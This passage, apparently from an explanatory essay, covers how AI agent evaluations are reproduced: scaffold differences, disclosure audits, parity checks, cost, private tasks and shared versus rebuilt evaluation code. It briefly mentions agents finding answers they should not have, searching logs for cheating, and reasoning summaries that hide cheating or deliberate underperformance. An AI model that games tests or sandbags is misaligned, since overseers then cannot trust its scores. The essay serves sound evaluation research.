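The most useful trajectories to read come from tasks that one version always solves and another never does. In the example, there were 12 tasks that the original agent solved in all five attempts and the rebuild never solved. On seven of them, the rebuild's runs ended just after a progress comment. On four, the scaffold had cut off the part of a network scan that listed the vulnerable service. On the last, the new grader rejected a correct answer because it ended in a line break. The laboratory also reads a sample of successful runs, in case an agent found the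 answer somewhere it shouldn't have been.

Failures that look identical in the score can have very different causes. The guide reports 24 runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b, three on each of the eight tasks. Thirteen failed, 11 because there was no result file and only two because the fit was wrong. A rebuilt scaffold that reminded the model to save its work might therefore raise the score a lot without improving the model's curve fitting.

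The log format can make it hard to tell a scaffold's fault from a model's. ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？* reports a case from Google's tests of a plugin for coding agents. The agent was supposed to load a file of instructions and follow them when searching the documentation, but it searched without following them. The scaffold had run the load and the search in parallel within one turn, and the model received the instructions only in the next turn. A plain chronological list of tool calls makes this look like the model's failure to follow instructions. Google concluded that logs have to show which calls belong to the same turn.

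Google also found that a language model acting as judge needs to see the agent's actions. In a test with 11 prompts, its judge read only the final answers and marked three runs as failures even though they had met the criteria. An agent might, for instance, check a command's syntax without mentioning it in its answer. Two teams with the same judge and criteria could get different scores if only one gave the judge the tool calls.

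The last step is to publish every remaining difference, whether or not it seems to matter. The laboratory would publish its table, the 42% result and its score on each task, along with the differences it never measured, such as the type of machine and the dates of the runs. A third team that got a different score would then know where to start looking for the cause.

### What published work discloses

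Outsiders rarely repeat an evaluation. According to research cited in the Hugging Face guide, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source. Anyone trying to repeat an evaluation would usually have to start from incomplete documentation.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited eight agent-benchmark papers for disclosure and gave them an average score of 0.38 out of 1. They read each paper with its public code repository and rated five fields as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). A paper's score is the unweighted average of the fields that apply to it.

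| Field | What full disclosure includes | Eight agent papers | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, size of the subset, grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold | Version, prompt, tools, stopping rule, image digest | 0.44 | – |
| Inference settings | Sampling method, attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by category, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |

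The scaffold field doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, and no agent paper disclosed the cost of its runs. These two fields account for only part of the gap between the groups, since the averages without them are 0.48 and 0.71. Individual agent papers ranged from 0.20 (SWE-bench and GAIA) to 0.70 (AgentBench).

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions in the twelve papers but no false statements. They conclude that evaluation software should record the settings automatically. Their patches, about 30 lines each, make two open-source agents write a settings file, called a manifest, after every run. Their checking program tests only whether the manifest's fields are present and have the right type, so it would accept a temperature of 999.

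Even a complete manifest would not be enough to rebuild the agent loop. The template identifies the system prompt by a hash, from which nobody can recover the text, and lists the tools only by name ("bash", "edit" and "submit"). It has no field for error messages or for what happens when the context fills up. If the scaffold's code is public, a reader can use its version number to find all of these details. If the code is secret, a reader can use the hash to confirm that two runs used the same prompt, but cannot learn what the prompt was.

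Zhang and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that a comparison between models is valid only if all the models use one disclosed scaffold, or if the evaluators vary the scaffold deliberately and report its effect. They want every benchmark submission to include a Harness Card that covers seven areas: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The card's fields include the error format, the retry policy and the method of summarising old steps, none of which are in the manifest.

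However, the card describes these things without reproducing them. In the worked example, the entry for tools is "Task-relevant tools; minimal schema; structured errors", and two programmers could build quite different interfaces from that. The card seems well suited to its purpose of helping readers find out whether a difference in scores might come from the model or the scaffold, but someone rebuilding the agent loop would still need the text and the code.

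The main experiment ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. Moving from the most basic scaffold to the most elaborate raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed them by 2.5 to 5 points. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models.

That ratio is partly a result of the study's design, because the models were chosen for their similar scores on a coding leaderboard and the basic scaffold had no retries, summaries or checks. A pair of models also swapped places in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on a half-point lead, which is a single run in 200. Disclosure still matters, because an undisclosed change that shifts a score by 8.5 points is enough to mislead a reader.

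Zhang and colleagues also support having everyone use one standard scaffold for some comparisons, but point out that any standard suits some models better than others and that companies have commercial reasons to use their own. They leave open how to stop a company from picking the scaffold that makes its model look best, which disclosure alone may not prevent.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) propose a shorter list of requirements in *Position*. They want leaderboards to require the model, the scaffold version, a hash of the environment, the dataset version, and at least one experiment that changes something other than the model. As evidence they cite the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. The entries come from different organisations, which may have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark.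 The experiment is the most useful requirement for someone rebuilding the agent loop, because version numbers can't show how sensitive the score is to a change in any of the components.

### Shared software and parity checks

Teams can use open-source evaluation frameworks such as Inspect and Harbor instead of writing their own. Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, the original version of the Hugging Face guide, that existing tasks, environments and tools let people concentrate on expertise in their field and on checking the evaluation.

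The guide follows its own advice by adapting a public Terminal-Bench task, running it in Harbor with Terminus 2 as the scaffold, and releasing the new tasks with the records of its six-model comparison. With eight synthetic spectra, the release is more a development set than a benchmark, but outsiders can inspect every part of it.

Larger tests can use the same tools. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) ran six open models on Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, using scaffolds not written for that benchmark, and published the code. All the runs took place on the servers of Hugging Face, which sells computing services and so has a commercial interest in this approach, though the published code makes the claims easier to check.

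Porting a benchmark to a shared framework can itself change the score. A parity check tests for this by running the same model on the same tasks in the original and ported versions and requiring the scores to agree within a set margin. The result holds only for the models tested, and it is weak evidence if a model solves nearly all or nearly none of the tasks in both versions.

The Inspect port of scBench uses a cheaper check, an automatic comparison of settings. This catches an edited prompt at once but would miss a parser that handles an unusual reply differently. Replaying saved trajectories could catch some of those parser differences, leaving fewer to discover in the expensive comparison with a live model.

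### Obstacles and partial remedies

Cost limits how many of these steps a team can take. The runs for the Princeton leaderboard cost about $40,000 in total, an average of $1.84 each. At that price, the 5,000 runs in the invented example would cost about $9,200. Zhang and colleagues paid only about $216 for the 1,800 runs in their experiment, or roughly 12 cents each. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, mentions agents that cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on the benchmark ExploitBench, not including the engineers' time.

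A team can save money by testing a subset of the tasks, provided it says so and chooses them before seeing the results. It can save more by reusing saved trajectories. Kapoor and colleagues released all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so anyone can test a new grader on them or search them for cheating without paying for new runs. But old logs can't show what an agent would have done in a different scaffold.

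Many evaluators keep their tasks private so the answers don't leak into training data. The company Artificial Analysis says 60% of the October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index is based on private test sets or withheld answers. The Hugging Face guide proposes keeping the questions secret while publishing the scaffold, the scoring method and the reasons for the task design. An outside team could then rebuild the agent and give it to the tasks' owner to run.

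Google DeepMind has piloted another option, a double-blind evaluation in which a secure computing enclave hides the test prompts from the model's owner and the model's weights from the evaluator. For agent tasks, someone would still need permission to read the trajectories, because they contain both the tasks and the model's output.

Tasks about weapons or serious cyberattacks are harder to share, because even one solved example could help an attacker. Vetted evaluators, such as government institutes, can receive them under controlled conditions. The owner could also publish harmless tasks in the same format, with scores and trajectories from the original agent. Outside teams would use these to debug their agent loops before anyone ran the loops on the real tasks. Matching the original results on harmless tasks would not guarantee a match on the dangerous ones, which may run longer or trigger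 refusals.

When the scaffold is a trade secret, its owner can still release the prompts and some trajectories, or let outsiders run the agent on the owner's servers without seeing the code. Outsiders could then rerun the evaluation but could not swap individual components, so they could measure a gap in results without learning its causes.

A retired model cannot be run again, which is why METR could not re-estimate several older models. Evaluators can partly make up for this by including a model with published weights in every evaluation. Another team could then run that model years later to check its rebuilt agent loop, although matching results would not guarantee that the retired model would have performed the same in both loops.

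Of the obstacles to reproduction, the lack of access to a model without its safeguards affects safety decisions most directly, because blocked requests can make a capable model look incapable. Developers can solve this by giving selected evaluators a version with the classifiers switched off. Access to raw reasoning is also limited. Chen and colleagues observe that leading companies now release summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original text, which makes it harder for outsiders to detect cheating or deliberate underperformance.

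An evaluator working inside the laboratory could avoid most of these restrictions by having access to private tasks, the original scaffold, old models and raw reasoning. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and critics questioned the firm's expertise, according to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy and a co-author of its guide, said the qualifications for this work need far more standardisation. She also said that trust in a result depends largely on whether others can reproduce it and have enough access to the model, and that open weights help with this.

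Embedded evaluators depend on the company's cooperation. Chen and colleagues write that real independence requires, among other things, freedom from retaliation and the ability to share findings. Embedding evaluators is most useful when they are allowed to replace parts of the agent and publish what changed, rather than only rerun the company's code.

### Shared code or independent code

A new agent loop can be worth writing even when good shared code exists, because shared code gives every user the same errors, such as the test examples in τ-bench's airline prompt and the leaked solutions in SWE-Bench Pro. However, most of the rebuilds and ports described earlier began with faults that someone had to find and repair. Kapoor and colleagues say that their shared evaluation software removes common implementation bugs and cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

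A simple model shows when each approach gives the more accurate answer. Suppose *k* teams measure the same agent and average their scores.

```
typical error of the average, all teams using shared code:  √(c² + d²/k)
typical error of the average, every team rebuilding:        r/√k

c = error in the shared code
d = each team's own error when running the shared code
r = error of a single rebuild
```

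With illustrative values of *c* = 4, *d* = 2 and *r* = 8 points, one team would be off by about 4.5 points with shared code and by 8 with a rebuild. Adding teams barely reduces the error with shared code, because *c* never averages out. With four teams, the average is off by about 4 points under either approach. The model is too favorable to rebuilding because it assumes that mistakes are as likely to raise the score as to lower it, but first attempts at a rebuild mostly score too low. Four independent rebuilds of the same evaluation are also very unlikely, given that 98.2% of results come from one source. For a single number, well-tested shared code is usually the better choice.

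The main reason to rebuild the agent loop is to find errors that rerunning the original code would only repeat. To distinguish those errors from its own mistakes, the team needs the original agent for comparison. Rerunning the shared code first and then replacing its parts is therefore more useful than doing either alone. Chen and colleagues also see value in disagreement, because evaluators who get conflicting results with different methods may discover that a definition was vague.

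Some parts take much less effort to write independently than others. A second grader can score the saved runs without model calls, and it would catch faults like the rejected line break in the example. A second agent loop needs thousands of new runs, so it makes most sense where a release decision depends on the score. An independent set of tasks takes the most effort because experts have to write and test the tasks, but neither a new grader nor a new loop can show that the original tasks measured the wrong skill.
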